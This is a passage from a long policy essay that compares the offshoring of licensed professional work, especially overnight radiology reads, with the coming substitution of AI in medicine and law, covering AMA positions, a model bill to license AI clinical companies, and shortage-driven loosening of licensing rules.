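# What the offshoring of licensed professional work predicts about responses to AI substitution

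## What licensing covers and how professional work was sent abroad

Offshoring means sending work to a provider in another country, whether in the same firm or another. It became common in manufacturing and in back-office work such as call centres, and from the late 1990s it spread to the licensed professions and related work. American hospitals sent night-time scans to doctors in Sydney and Bangalore, accountants sent tax returns to India, and a few large companies opened offices there to draft contracts. By early 2006 hundreds of American hospitals were buying some medical service from overseas, according to UCSF's *Medical outsourcing carries implications for health care policy and practice*, a summary of an article by the physician Robert Wachter.

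Licensing boards, hospitals, insurers and public health programmes could each refuse professional work done abroad, so cheaper labour alone was not enough to move it there. Many of these bodies now have to decide what artificial intelligence (AI) may do in the professions, and their treatment of offshore workers is one of the few precedents.

### What a licence does

An occupational licence is a credential from a government agency that gives a person legal authority to do a particular job. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, distinguish it from two weaker arrangements. Certification protects a job title but lets anyone do the work, and registration is compulsory but requires no particular qualification. Licences are held by people rather than firms, and in the United States the states issue most of them. Legislatures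 have seldom repealed licensing laws, which Carollo and colleagues estimate covered about 5% of the workforce in 1950 and cover more than 20% today.

A licence controls who can enter a profession. Applicants usually have to complete a set education, pay fees, pass examinations and meet a standard of "good moral character", according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing*. The law also allows only licensed professionals to perform or approve certain tasks, known as reserved tasks, and anyone else who does so commits the offence of unauthorised practice. For example, Indian lawyers may not practise law in the United States or England, so Indian firms with clients there supply only legal support, according to a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The body that admits professionals can also discipline them, by setting standards of conduct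 and expelling anyone who seriously breaches them.

Because the definition of a reserved task includes the words "or approve", a professional can pass much of the labour to a junior, a clerk or a firm overseas and then give the sign-off, the formal approval that makes the professional answerable for the work. Bar associations and accounting bodies later had to decide what a professional who signs off on work from abroad owes the client.

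*Offshoring Radiology Services to India* (Levy and Yu, 2006) explains licensing by the client's difficulty in judging professional work. A buyer of machine parts can measure a sample, but a professional handles special cases by comparing each with past ones, so a few good results do not prove competence. Governments therefore vouch for the person. A less flattering explanation is that licences keep competitors out. Carollo and colleagues found evidence for both. Occupations whose errors could do consumers more harm were more likely to need a licence and tended to need one earlier. But the chance that a state regulated an occupation also rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a professional association there, and surges of immigrant workers in the era of mass European migration made regulation more likely too. This evidence suggests that a profession facing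 a new competitor will ask for rules.

### One scan, overnight

Suppose a patient arrives at a small American hospital at two in the morning in 2005 and needs a CT scan, a set of cross-sectional X-ray images. The doctors who read the hospital's scans are asleep, but they have a contract with a nighthawk service, a company that reads scans remotely at night, often from a time zone where it is day. NightHawk Radiology, which claimed to lead this market, served about 860 hospitals, mainly from reading rooms in Sydney and Zurich. NightHawk Radiology Holdings' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2005, describes the route a scan took.

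A state medical board or a hospital could prevent a remote radiologist from reading a scan. Radiologists needed a licence from every state whose patients they read for. They also needed privileges, a hospital's permission to treat its patients, which its governing body grants after the medical staff have examined the doctor's credentials. NightHawk's 47 radiologists each held, on average, licences in 34 states and privileges at 415 hospitals, and the company employed more than 40 people full time to obtain and renew them. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Globalization comes to radiology* (2003), a rival's chief executive said hospital credentialing was the greatest barrier for overseas radiologists. A few states might license a doctor without American specialist certification, but the hospitals would not take that doctor on.

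Malpractice insurers could also block offshoring. Levy and Yu report that radiologists without an American residency (supervised hospital training after medical school), board certification, a state licence and hospital privileges could not get malpractice cover, and that doctors who referred images to them risked losing their own. One Indian firm abandoned a pilot service for this reason alone.

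Once those permissions are in place, a technologist at the hospital sends a request with the patient's basic details and transfers the images over an encrypted connection. Support staff in Sydney confirm receipt, check the patient's information and use the company's software to assign the scan to a radiologist with the right licence and privileges. The radiologist dictates the findings and checks the transcript. The support staff then proofread the report, send it to the emergency doctor and contact the hospital to make sure it arrived. The report is a preliminary read, a quick first interpretation to guide urgent treatment. Some emergency doctors objected to relying on such reads. An Atlanta radiologist told Diagnostic Imaging that referring doctors wondered why reports came from India, but stopped complaining once they learned of the reader's American training and saw the reports.

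In the morning a radiologist from the local practice looks at the same images and produces the final read, which is the signed interpretation. The local radiologist can overrule the preliminary read from Sydney, and the company logs any discrepancy. Patients and insurers pay only for the final read. The practice pays for the preliminary one itself, at $50 to $80 a scan in 2003.

The law bars Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, from paying for nearly all care outside the United States. *Services Not Provided Within United States* (2007), an instruction from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, extends the bar to any portion of a service that an American provider subcontracts abroad, and gives a radiologist in India as an example. Levy and Yu trace the ban to an old worry about people travelling to Mexico or Canada for treatment. It is unrelated to competence,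 since it applies equally to a Harvard-trained American working in Sydney. But it is a large part of why overseas radiologists' readings of scans were treated as preliminary, with a radiologist in the United States producing the final reading.

If a patient sued, the matter might be decided in court. In 2003 Leonard Berlin, who chaired radiology at a Chicago hospital, assessed an arrangement in which Indian radiologists advised American ones, who made the final decisions. He saw no legal problem with it, but expected a shrewd plaintiff's lawyer to use anything unusual about it against the doctor in front of a jury.

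The client could also refuse to send work abroad. Yale tried having scans read in India, and the doctors involved published a paper finding that the readings were as accurate as those done in New Haven. The New York Times reported that Yale then ended the programme, apparently because of internal complaints, though a spokeswoman cited communication costs and a lack of need.

Federal regulators have since partly removed one of these barriers. Until 2011, federal rules required each hospital to vet every remote doctor itself. A change that year was meant to give small and rural hospitals more flexibility (Federal Register, 2011), and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2019) a hospital may rely on vetting by the institution that supplies the doctor. The doctor must still hold a licence issued or recognised by the patient's state, and the parallel rule for small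 rural hospitals in the Code of Federal Regulations included the same condition as of August 2026.

Lawyers and accountants face fewer controls than radiologists. They answer to a licensing body, an insurer, the courts and their clients, but they do not need hospital privileges, and no programme like Medicare pays for most of their work. Levy and Yu therefore expected most professional services to move abroad more easily than radiology.

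### Offshoring, outsourcing and software

Outsourcing is different from offshoring. *Offshoring of High-Value Functions* (Kshetri and Dholakia, 2010) defines business process outsourcing as the long-term contracting of a firm's non-core work to an external provider, who may be next door. GE Plastics offshored without outsourcing in 2001, when it set up its own base in India to draft contracts. A Wisconsin hospital outsourced within the United States by sending its night scans to a radiology group in Hawaii for full reads, as The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, described in about 2006. The hospital's medical director said that staff did not even notice the distance. A company in Bangalore, by contrast, did mostly preliminary reads, with final reads on about a fifth of its cases.

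AI substitution is software doing a task that a professional would otherwise have done, with or without a professional's approval. Where no professional approves the individual case, the software is autonomous AI. In 2003 the Indian technology company Wipro was selling a service similar to AI substitution with professional approval, but with people in place of the software. A junior radiologist in Bangalore drafted a diagnosis, a more senior colleague checked it, and a certified radiologist in the United States edited and signed the report. A Wipro manager told Diagnostic Imaging that it was "like manual computer-aided diagnosis". Wipro estimated that the service made the American radiologists 30% to 40% more productive, a gain partly offset by its cost, and planned to have at least 500 Indian radiologists in its network by the end of 2005. In 2006 Levy and Yu counted about fifteen radiologists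 in India reading American scans across all companies.

### The waves, in order

Routine software coding and customer support moved abroad first, in the 1990s, followed by accounting, engineering and legal work, according to an account by the labour scholar Sarosh Kuruvilla published by the business school ESCP.

Medical transcription, the typing up of doctors' dictated notes, was the first professional support work to be offshored on a large scale. It needs no licence, but sending it abroad gives foreign workers access to confidential records. In 2003 a transcriber in Pakistan threatened to post an American medical centre's patient files on the internet unless her pay went up. According to figures collected by Kshetri and Dholakia, India's transcription revenue grew from $32 million in 1998 to $195 million in 2006. The industry still fell far short of forecasts. One industry estimate had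 160,000 Indians doing this work by 2008, but the count for 2007 was 20,000. Levy and Yu noted that speech recognition software was by then slowly taking over the typing.

By the mid-2000s, American firms were sending tax returns abroad to be prepared. Routine returns suited offshoring because the tax code is a set of step-by-step rules, so a firm could check a sample of returns to see whether the preparer had applied the rules properly. Rules of this kind had already made tax software possible.

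Scans began to be sent abroad in large numbers after 2001, when the first American nighthawk company opened. The New York Times described how the work moved from radiologists reading at home to Americans stationed in Sydney, and then to readers in lower-cost countries. NightHawk's revenue rose from $4.7 million in 2002 to $64.1 million in 2005. Nearly all of that growth came from American-certified doctors living abroad rather than cheaper foreign doctors.

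Legal offshoring grew quickly at about the same time. After GE Plastics, other corporate legal departments and some law firms offshored contract review, patent filing, legal research and the sorting of documents for lawsuits. The Communications of the ACM column gives hourly prices of $250 to $300 for an American associate, about $60 for an American paralegal and $30 for an Indian legal professional. The work became more demanding, and ESCP reports that it came to include contract drafting and due diligence, which second- and third-year associates at large American firms had once done.

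There is less evidence on the offshoring of engineering drawings and design work. Kuruvilla cites one study that linked engineering offshoring to flat median salaries for American engineers, but says the few empirical studies of professional offshoring disagree. That disagreement is a reason for caution about all the evidence, which is most extensive for radiology, the most heavily protected case.

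### Why the record may bear on AI

Offshoring and AI have three things in common that matter to a licensing body. The work leaves the licensed person's hands, it usually costs less, and the client has trouble telling whether the result is any good. A nighthawk read, though, was cheap only in comparison with keeping a local radiologist up all night. Levy and Yu add that the same tasks should be exposed to both offshoring and AI, because a task that people can describe in rules is easier to program and also easier to hand to a stranger and check afterwards.

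One weakness of the analogy between offshoring and AI substitution is that every requirement for reading overnight scans was meant for a person. A radiologist in Bangalore could, with enough years and money, train in the United States, pass the boards, obtain a licence and buy insurance, and a few did. The number of such radiologists also limited how much work could move abroad, a limit that doesn't apply to software.

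The offshoring record can be read as supporting three predictions about AI, depending on how one weighs the evidence. The supervision view is that professions will admit AI as they admitted offshore workers, with a licensed person signing off on the work. This fits Yu and Levy's conclusion in *Offshoring Professional Services* (2010) that national institutions and occupational rules continue to define professional work. The shortage view is that licensing rules loosen where professionals are scarce and a payer or government wants more capacity. Levy and Yu similarly expected a country short of architects to admit foreign ones more readily than a country with too many. The discontinuity view is that AI lifts the limits that kept offshoring small, so the record understates the change to come. Levy and Yu leaned this way in 2006, when they predicted that software able to read simple images would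 affect radiologists more than competition from India would.

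## The view that professions will keep control by supervising the new provider

According to the supervision view, professions facing a cheaper provider put up some early resistance, then stop contesting who does the work and insist on deciding who approves it.

### Who decides who may practise

The view draws on the sociologist Eliot Freidson, who in 1970 described American doctors as having "professional dominance". Doctors decide who may legally practise medicine. Levy and Yu point out that programmers, call centre operators and factory workers have no such power over their own occupations. Freidson also stressed that doctors direct the work of other health occupations, such as nursing, without taking direction from them. A hospital can therefore hire many new helpers without threatening its doctors, as long as the helpers work on doctors' orders.

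Yu and Levy looked for the effects of this kind of control by comparing the offshoring of scans from the United States, Britain and Singapore. Earlier theories had tried to predict which jobs would move abroad from the nature of the tasks, such as whether they could be written down as rules. Those theories don't explain why three countries that produce the same kinds of scan treated Indian radiologists so differently, which Yu and Levy attributed to national institutions and occupational rules. The incentive to offshore was strong, since an Indian radiologist earned about $35,000 a year, less than a tenth of the American median, as Nafziger reported in *Radiology too "extreme" for outsourcing* (2010). Regulation was only part of the reason so little work moved, because India also had too few radiologists with the right training.

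American radiologists were still worried. James Thrall, whose department had worked on a research project in Bangalore, appeared on the front page of the New York Times in 2003, and trainees across the country thought he was "destroying their career opportunities". Thrall told Diagnostic Imaging that radiologists' real concerns were the quality of overseas services and the profession's ability to control them.

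The final read each morning protected patients by checking the overnight reader's work, and it kept the fee with the local practice. Levy and Yu, drawing on a dissertation by Ari Goelman, add that the second read eased practices' fear of losing control over their patients. A radiology practice depends on referrals from other doctors, and having its name on the report helps it keep them. Because the same signature serves both patients and the practice, an outsider cannot easily tell how much the rule exists for each.

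Indian firms fitted themselves into this hierarchy. One employed radiologists with Indian qualifications to assist its American-certified ones, much as trainees do in an American hospital. Another, the firm that gave up its pilot because it lacked malpractice cover, turned to building three-dimensional models from scans, a job that American hospitals give to technicians. It wanted work that would not "tread on anyone's toes". In Singapore, the health ministry sent X-rays from two public clinics to India, and local radiologists objected in the press. The X-rays still went abroad, but the ministry asked Singapore's College of Radiologists to judge whether an overseas provider was suitable, and made the local senders accountable for quality.

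### What the American Medical Association adopted in 2026

The American Medical Association (AMA) has taken a similar position on AI. At its annual meeting in June 2026, delegates adopted policies that, according to the AMA's announcement, treat AI as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment".

The delegates also told the AMA to lobby for laws on autonomous and semiautonomous tools that diagnose, prescribe or manage care. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that such a tool would have to work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician", and come with auditable data on its safety and efficacy. The direction requirement is looser than it sounds, because a doctor could arguably meet it by ordering that software handle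 a patient's routine refills, without approving each one.

Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that the resolution came from Texas, where the state medical association had already opposed AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool. Philip Bernard, who chairs the association's AI committee, wanted a physician "actively engaged in any kind of clinical decision making".

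Older AMA policy is more exact about who that physician must be. It calls for a "qualified human" to intervene in clinical decisions that AI influences, meaning a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. The policy allows a few exceptions. It appears in the background to *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution in which the physician Roxanne Tyroch went further and asked for model laws to prevent medical boards from giving AI "providers" an independent licence. In June the delegates ordered a study of licensing for autonomous AI.

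On October 13 the AMA published a governance framework for agentic AI (software that carries out tasks with some independence) that takes on clinical functions. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an article by Azra Bihorac in the newsletter Nonalgorithmic, quotes the framework's main principle: "Clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." The AMA used the word "licensure" for AI, but defined it in a footnote as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity" and added that this was not a licence to practise medicine. Bihorac contrasts this with a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group, which would license AI companies as health care providers.

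The AMA concedes more in the footnote than it did in the June policies. It now accepts that software could earn authorisation for one defined function by performing well, and such an authorisation resembles the privileges a hospital grants a doctor. Whether doctors keep control then depends on who sets the tests. If medical bodies do, they are in the position of Singapore's College of Radiologists. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also has a claim to set them. In August it issued a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices somewhat as physicians are assessed, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*.

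In November the American Medical Association announced that it was drawing "a clear line" between AI as a support for health care and the practice of medicine, under the headline "Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor". The American Bar Association had taken a similar position in its 2024 Formal Opinion 512, which holds lawyers responsible for work done with generative AI.

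All of these are statements about what ought to happen, made by bodies whose members would lose income if it did not. The AMA cannot pass laws, so its policies support a forecast only if doctors usually get what they ask for.

### The obstacles that Dranove and Garthwaite expect

The economists Dranove and Garthwaite (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Healthcare Value Chain*, think that doctors will usually keep control by supervising AI. They expect AI to meet obstacles in American medicine that it would not meet in a factory, mainly from doctors themselves.

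Their main evidence is an earlier attempt to overrule doctors. When employers complained about the cost of health benefits, insurers hired companies to review treatment decisions. A nurse typed a patient's details into a program that applied set criteria for whether the patient needed hospital care. If the patient didn't meet them, the insurer could refuse to pay. In a survey from the late 1990s, 60% of the doctors who responded reported serious problems with outside reviews and limits on their decisions. They complained that the criteria were opaque, and that the program ignored how a patient sounded and whether anyone was at home to help. Patients trusted their doctors more than their insurers. Many states passed laws exposing insurers to malpractice rules, and according to Dranove and Garthwaite, insurers had made the reviews merely advisory by the early 2000s.

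Doctors were much more willing to accept advice. Dranove and Garthwaite expect the same split with AI. They predict that doctors will tolerate software that complements their work, but that "AI that substitutes for physicians will be met with stubborn resistance". They add that developers who foresee this resistance will avoid building substitutes, so some of its effect will be invisible.

The doctors' victory over the insurers did not last. In 2026 the AMA complained that health plans increasingly use algorithms to deny or cut payment for care. Texas doctors had to win a new law in 2025 to stop insurers from relying wholly or partly on AI to make such refusals. Doctors seem to keep more control where the patient has to trust somebody than where the payer chooses the tool.

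Malpractice law also favours supervision. Dranove and Garthwaite read two California cases from the 1980s as leaving doctors responsible for treatment decisions even when an insurer has intervened. A doctor who blindly follows software could likewise be held liable, and may be the only person who is easy to sue, since many people and companies contribute to an AI system. A doctor who ignores accurate software could also be sued for a mistake it would have caught.

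Another predicted obstacle has not held back general-purpose models much. In 2022 Dranove and Garthwaite thought that developers would struggle to get patient data, which American hospitals hold in separate, heavily customised systems and which privacy law protects. In August 2026 a group including Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, argued in the medical journal JAMA that generative AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five cognitive tasks, such as making diagnoses and prescribing treatment.

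The way Medicare sets fees may hurt doctors if AI lets a nurse practitioner, a nurse with advanced training, match them at some task. Medicare prices each service mainly by the time and overhead needed to provide it, and most private insurers copy its relative prices. In an ordinary market the doctor's price would fall, but under Medicare's system it may not, which gives payers a reason to send patients to the nurse. The supervision view could then be right that a licensed person will supervise the software, but doctors could still lose work to cheaper supervisors.

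### The forecast, and how it could fail

The supervision view predicts that AI will spread among professionals as a supervised tool, that autonomous use will stay rare, and that AI will not reduce the number of professionals.

The first is already close to true in medicine. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that 81% of physicians in a 2026 AMA survey used AI in their professional work, roughly double the share in 2023. The figure counts any use at work, so it doesn't measure how closely doctors check the software's output.

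"Rare" should mean a small share of cases, since a few pilots are compatible with the view. Utah already has one, in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions. The prediction would fail if a large payer began covering autonomous work on a common reserved task, such as reading routine X-rays, or if many states allowed it. Emanuel and his co-authors expect autonomous AI that is better than doctors to be ready for some medical workflows by 2030. Their forecast is about the software's abilities, and the supervision view is about what it will be allowed to do, so both could be right. If the software is plainly good enough in 2030 but still needs a doctor's signature, that would be strong evidence for the supervision view.

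Headcount is harder to test, because population, public budgets and training places also affect it. It would react late too. Dranove and Garthwaite note that doctors may have far worse options outside medicine, which makes them reluctant to leave. A drop in trainees and first jobs would be an earlier sign. As of 2006, Levy and Yu had found no evidence that offshoring had displaced radiologists or technologists in any of the countries that sent scans abroad.

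### Keeping the signature and losing the work

The main objection to the supervision view is that a profession can keep formal control and still lose most of the work. Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes to read a scan and four to check a report that software has drafted. Radiologists still sign every report, but each can sign two and a half times as many. Unless demand for scans grows as much, radiologists will have less work. Wipro's service in Bangalore, where people drafted the reports, had offered a smaller gain of the same kind.

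A profession can also defend a narrower set of tasks. Whyte, responding to the JAMA article, told Axios he did not think "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine. By that definition, software could take over much testing without crossing the AMA's line. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) describes physicians as adapting to new tools throughout history while "preserving the core responsibilities that define the profession". Physicians can keep those responsibilities and still lose the paid work around them. Dranove and Garthwaite saw the same danger in the insurers' reviews, which they thought could turn doctors into "technicians who merely followed directions".

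Supervision may also reduce the supply of people able to supervise. A British radiologist told Levy and Yu that if all the simple spine scans went abroad, trainees would have fewer ordinary cases to learn from. The AMA's qualified human must be able to do the job unaided, and doctors learn to do that on the cases that software would take first. Emanuel and his co-authors argue that AI already threatens the skills of practising doctors, and that keeping a human in the loop may make outcomes worse. In one hip fracture study that Dranove and Garthwaite cite, radiologists who relied on the software missed 9% of fractures, down from 17%, but they missed 12% when they also weighed their own reading. A single study of one kind of fracture is weak evidence, but it counts against the safety argument for the signature.

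Defenders of the supervision view can reply that demand did grow. Medicare alone counted 106 million scanning procedures in 1997 and 150 million in 2003, and American radiologists were in short supply throughout the nighthawk boom. They can also say that checking takes real work, since a reviewer who must be able to do the job independently, and who will be sued for missing something, is unlikely to approve a report in a few seconds.

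The reply about demand is reasonable, but the offshoring record cannot settle what will happen to jobs. Two radiologists read each nighthawk scan, so supervision added labour, and practices accepted the duplication to avoid covering the night themselves. A hospital that buys AI to save money will want the reviewer to do less than a full second read, and no American radiology practice in the offshoring years had to find out how much less was safe.

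## The view that licensing rules give way when professionals are scarce

The shortage view rests on an argument that Levy and Yu made about architects in 2006. A country with a serious shortage of architects will learn how to judge foreign ones and admit those who seem good, "even at the risk of accepting some who do not meet its standards". If it has plenty of architects, it is under no pressure to do this and can simply exclude foreign ones.

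A licensing body can err by admitting someone incompetent or by turning away someone who would have done good work. Turning away good people does little harm when clients can go to other professionals, but in a shortage those clients may get no service at all. A sensible body therefore accepts more risk of admitting incompetent people as its profession gets scarcer. The argument should apply to software at least as strongly as to foreign professionals, because a program that passes can serve many clients, which spreads out the cost of testing it.

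Some of the evidence fits this view. Governments in Britain and Singapore turned to offshore readers to shorten waits for scans, and American regulators eased the vetting of remote doctors in 2011 with small and rural hospitals in mind.

### A licence for companies that practise medicine with AI

The fullest American proposal built on this reasoning is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, which was founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. The August version, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), calls provider shortages and waiting times "present harms, not hypothetical ones" and describes delay as a choice to let them continue.

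The licence would go to a company as a new kind of health care provider. A company would need one for any AI that treats patients without a human reviewing each case, and for most supervised AI that carries out treatment itself. Software that only advises a doctor would usually be exempt. At the highest level of autonomy, the software could diagnose, treat and prescribe within its approved scope, but could not prescribe controlled drugs.

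New licences would be provisional, normally for two years. During that time a state official could confine the service to areas short of doctors, cap its number of patients, or require doctors to confirm a set number of its decisions. The limits on place and numbers would not apply to a consenting patient if a doctor attested that the patient lived in a shortage area, could not see a suitable clinician in reasonable time, or had one of several serious conditions. Scarcity would thus override much of the caution built into the trial period.

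To get a full licence, the company would have to show that its software matched or exceeded "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. That wording comes from negligence law, where it describes the minimum standard of care a patient is entitled to expect, so software could arguably qualify while performing worse than the average specialist.

The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and 90 more to decide, with a 30-day extension for some ethics reviews. If the official missed the deadline, the company could obtain a provisional licence by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. That licence would last 90 days or until the official decided, whichever came first. A small agency that had never tested clinical software could easily miss the deadline.

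The bill would also take control of clinical AI away from medical boards. An official in the state's occupational licensing division would grant and revoke licences, with advice from nine people whom the governor appoints and can dismiss at will. Four would be licensed practitioners, four would be experts in fields such as AI or health administration, and one would represent the public. Any rule that materially narrowed what the companies may do would need written findings of a risk to patients and six of the nine votes, so the four experts could block it. Other licensing boards could not restrict the use of licensed AI services.

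Each company would need malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, adjusted for the number of patients, and a bond of at least $50,000. The drafters' example is $1 million per claim and $3 million in total, which are ordinary limits for one doctor. A fault in software that treats thousands of people could use up $3 million quickly, so whether the coverage is adequate depends largely on how a state adjusts for the number of patients.

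Companies that substantially complied with the act during the provisional period would get a cap, set by each state, on non-economic damages, which mainly compensate for pain and suffering. The cap would not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and patients could still recover lost earnings and medical costs. Even so, patients' claims would be weakest in the years when the software was least proven. By contrast, a November 2026 draft law from officials in Utah, which already has a prescription pilot, would give companies no protection from malpractice claims, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

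A state licence would not guarantee payment. Under the bill, private insurers could not refuse to cover a service solely because a licensed AI company had provided it. But the bill cannot require Medicare to pay, and a state that covered such services under Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes, would have to use its own money until CMS agreed to contribute. Federal payment rules limited overseas radiologists to preliminary reads, and they could similarly limit AI companies that hold state licences.

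### What happened in Iowa and Idaho

Legislators in Iowa and Idaho introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026, and neither passed. Under the Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, an eleven-member board would have granted the licences, whereas the August version gives that power to the state official. Iowa House lawmakers advanced the bill in March after a hearing where Cicero's lobbyist was the only speaker in favour, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). A lobbyist for the Iowa Independent Physician Group wanted a trained human as a "safety check".

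The Idaho bill also met free-market opposition. Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, an analysis for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, scored it at minus six, partly because its licence, bond and insurance requirements would be new barriers to entering the market. Doctors thought the bill was too permissive, and a shortage of doctors did not persuade either group to support it.

Two defeats in a first year are weak evidence, since state bills often fail several times before they pass. The Cicero Institute has since revised the text, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative network that circulates model bills among state legislators, posted a nearly identical draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, for its members to debate. The shortage is also only part of the sponsors' case. In *Unleashing Clinical AI*, a January 2026 memo on the first version, the institute promised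 "legal certainty for investors" and said start-ups could work without waiting years for federal clearance.

### Proposals to license AI as a clinician

Several academics want to license clinical AI on stricter terms. In April 2026 Alon Bergman of the University of Pennsylvania published a proposal in JAMA with Ezekiel Emanuel and Robert Wachter, the physician who had written about medical outsourcing twenty years earlier. As Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, an AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the American medical licensing examination. It would then work in a clinic under review, as a resident does, before receiving a licence for defined tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps but leave prescribing to a clinician. The licence would need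 renewing every year or two.

The median is, in theory, a harder test than Cicero's prudent provider, though an examination score is weaker evidence of performance with real patients than the clinic period would be. Bergman and his co-authors also want a new federal office to certify the systems, and its decisions would bind the states. Under Cicero's plan, each state would decide for itself, and companies could then use a licence from one state in another with a similar law.

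Bergman makes the shortage argument more directly than Cicero does, claiming that AI that makes existing clinicians more productive is "capped by clinician supply" and cannot close a gap of tens of thousands of doctors, so only software that works largely unsupervised adds real capacity. But the United States has about a million doctors, so the gap is less than a tenth of the total, and a modest rise in productivity would cover it on average. The argument is much stronger for Bergman's own example, a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians, because there may be nobody there to make more productive.

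Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, had proposed licensing AI for a different reason. The FDA's rules for medical software suit narrow tools from one manufacturer, whereas one company may build a general model, another adapt it and a third add features. Penn LDI's side-by-side comparison with the existing rules for clinicians shows that the proposal has an equivalent for each stage of a doctor's career, including national board examinations, a supervised "residency" and local privileges that a hospital could withdraw. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for riskier functions, and developers would become liable as the software gained autonomy on lower-risk ones. Bressman and colleagues thought that independent practice by AI "may still be a stretch". They were responding to the Healthy Technology Act, a federal bill introduced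 in January 2025 (ABC News, *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs*, 2025), under which AI could prescribe drugs if the FDA approved it and the state authorised it.

Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, rejects the comparison between AI agents and clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports that he argued in September that an AI agent is "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any clinician. This is a serious objection to the shortage view, because software's ability to serve many people makes it attractive in a shortage but also multiplies its mistakes. If a state licenses a weak program, the same error could occur in every clinic that uses it, whereas the harm from admitting a weak foreign architect is limited to some bad buildings.

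### The objections of doctors and nurses

Clinicians' organisations dispute that software is a remedy for shortages. Vicky Byrd heads the Montana Nurses Association, in a state that may be the next to consider the Cicero bill. In *Healthcare workers warn*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union that also represents health workers, she says the bill would give hospitals "one more reason not to invest in safe staffing". Michael Massey, a resident doctor in Maryland, adds that if hospitals use AI for primary care visits, fewer doctors will choose primary care, which would deepen the shortage. That is plausible, and it resembles the older worry that sending simple scans abroad would spoil radiologists' training. But Massey offers no evidence for it, and the union's members would lose work if the bill succeeded.

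The bill creates a provider–patient relationship with civil liability and compulsory insurance, so Massey's further claim that there would be no accountability when the software made a mistake is too strong. But the company's medical director would not be automatically liable for what the software did. Nonalgorithmic points out that a board can examine a doctor, ask for an explanation and impose discipline, whereas under the bill a state could only fine the company or remove its licence.

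The unions also fear that hospitals could challenge staffing requirements by citing the bill's stated aim of protecting public health rather than the economic interests of traditional professions. It is unclear whether a court would read the bill that way, but the fear gives unions a reason to fight the bill even where doctors are scarce.

### Two shortages with different results

Accounting is the best recent American example of a shortage loosening licensing rules. Most states had come to require 150 semester hours of college study to become a certified public accountant, about a year more than a bachelor's degree. As fewer students entered the profession, accounting firms and state societies blamed the extra year. In January 2025 Ohio passed a law that lets candidates replace it with a second year of work experience but still requires the national examination, and more than a dozen states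 did the same within the year.

The new rule may add fewer accountants than its supporters hope. Le and Shah (2026), in *Occupation-Specific Education Requirements and Occupational Silos*, studied changes that states made to their course requirements at different times. Where states required more hours of accounting courses, accountants earned a smaller premium for holding the licence, which would discourage people from entering. But they also spent more of their careers in accounting and moved less often to other occupations. Dropping required courses could therefore bring more people into accounting but also lead more of them to leave later.

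Radiology also had a shortage, but its entry rules stayed in place. According to figures in Levy and Yu, the United States had about 27,000 radiologists and was adding about 500 a year before retirements, or less than 2%, while Medicare's scans were growing by about 6% a year. *American diagnostic radiology moves offshore*, a law journal article on the trade, argued that the shortage would push reading abroad and that the United States should promote this, but it counted licensing as a "Significant Barrier". Applicants competed fiercely for places in the required American residency, which helps explain why so few radiologists in India read American scans.

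The two professions differ in who suffered from the shortage. Partners in accounting firms could not find junior staff, and they had influence over the state societies that lobbied for change. Radiologists had more work and high pay, and they could cover night shifts by hiring Americans in Sydney. The small hospitals and patients who lacked radiologists had no say over who could qualify. Levy and Yu allowed for this when they wrote that admission also depends on the power of local professionals to limit competition. Accountants also made room only for more accountants, who would sit the same examination and pay dues to the same societies.

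State legislatures can change licensing rules without a profession's agreement, and some are considering doing so for foreign doctors. The American College of Surgeons (2026) described a state bill that would give foreign-trained doctors provisional licences to work in counties with fewer than a million residents. They would practise under the indirect supervision of a doctor in the same specialty and could seek a full licence after four years. The bill resembles the Cicero bill, which also has a trial period and favours underserved places. It comes two decades after the radiologist shortage, which did not loosen licensing rules.

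If the shortage view is right about AI, approval should come first where the body that sets the rules is also responsible for providing care, such as a state running clinics in counties without doctors, and late, if at all, in specialties whose members control entry and benefit from scarcity. Cicero seems to have reached the same conclusion, since its bill moves the decision from the medical board to an official who answers to the state government.

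## The view that AI removes the limits that kept offshoring small

People who hold the supervision or shortage view treat AI as a newcomer much like the foreign professional. People who hold the discontinuity view think offshoring stayed small for reasons that don't apply to software. The Christian Post reported that at Davos in 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari likened AI systems, including AI doctors, to millions of immigrants who "travel at the speed of light without any need of visas".

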